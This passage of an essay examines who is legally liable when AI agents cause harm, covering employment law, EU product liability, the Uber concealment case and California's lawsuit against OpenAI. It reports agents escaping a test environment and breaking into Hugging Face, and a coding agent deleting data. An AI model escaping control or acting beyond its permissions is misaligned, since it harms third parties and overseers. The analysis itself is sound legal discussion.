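Vendors can also face claims from people who never signed their contracts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue the theory that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring decisions. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The theory fits an AI agent that makes decisions for a customer better than one that only deletes old logs.

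The EU is extending its product liability rules to software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. People harmed by a defective product will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Companies can't claim, and the directive doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A car-rental business that loses its bookings because of an agent would therefore have no claim against the maker under the directive, though a family whose photographs an agent destroys might.

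An engineer who sets up a bad agent is much more likely to lose her job than to have to pay for the damage. Employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work, although the employee can be liable as well. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver who had carelessly injured a colleague. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases.

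Hiding a failure is far more dangerous for an individual. In 2016, hackers used an access key from Uber's private code on GitHub to copy data from its AWS storage. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time of the breach, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The charges did not depend on who had left the key in the code. A name in an agent's sponsor field doesn't by itself make that person legally liable, but it could become evidence of who knew about a problem and could have stopped it.

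### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case may clarify how far a company is liable for agents that go beyond their task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" and blames inadequate safeguards (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

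IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of the company's testing, and that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the court to treat the agents as legal actors, because both concern what OpenAI did or failed to do.

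OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This may be true, but the tugboat owner could have made much the same argument. It could also help the state, since a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. OpenAI's better answer may be the steps it has taken since July, which include stronger safeguards and published reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). However, these steps don't show that its earlier precautions were adequate.

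The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000. The court might count differently, but the state's requests that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits probably matter more to a company of its size.

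No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI both made the models and ran the tests, so even a clear ruling wouldn't establish how a vendor that builds an agent and a customer that deploys it should divide responsibility.

### Whether deployers should bear the liability alone

Strict liability means that a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. The case for applying it to deployers rests mostly on control. The deployer chooses the agent's task and permissions, and decides whether anyone can recover deleted files. It also profits from the agent's work. If it has to pay for every wrong deletion, it has good reason to narrow the agent's role in advance. Victims can also claim from a company they know without first proving whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or a tool. The law already treats employers in a similar way, although a victim normally still has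 to show that the employee did something wrong.

The argument for sharing liability is that the deployer controls only part of the system and can't inspect how the model makes decisions or test it as widely as its maker can. A vendor sees failures across thousands of customers and can fix a dangerous default for all of them at once. At PocketOS, the founder chose to use a coding agent, but Railway had designed the process that issued an account-wide token and the interface that deleted volumes immediately. If Railway bore none of the cost of such incidents, it would have less reason to change either. A small deployer may also go bankrupt, leaving the victims with nothing.

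Large companies can buy insurance and negotiate better contracts, as defenders of strict deployer liability can argue, but a small car-rental software company has little chance of persuading a cloud provider to remove its liability limit. On the other hand, vendors often can't know that a particular bucket holds the only copy of something important, and if they had to pay for every loss, some customers would take less care with their backups.

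EU data protection law already has a workable compromise. When several organisations are responsible for damage from the same processing of personal data, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares. Extending this rule to damage caused by agents would let a customer of PocketOS claim from PocketOS, which could then seek a share from Railway or the agent's maker if either company's design had contributed to the loss. The deployer would still have a strong reason to limit permissions, because it would pay first and might not get the money back. But the right to recover a share is worth little if the contract caps it at a year's fees, so a legislature that wanted vendors to bear part of the cost would also have to restrict those caps.
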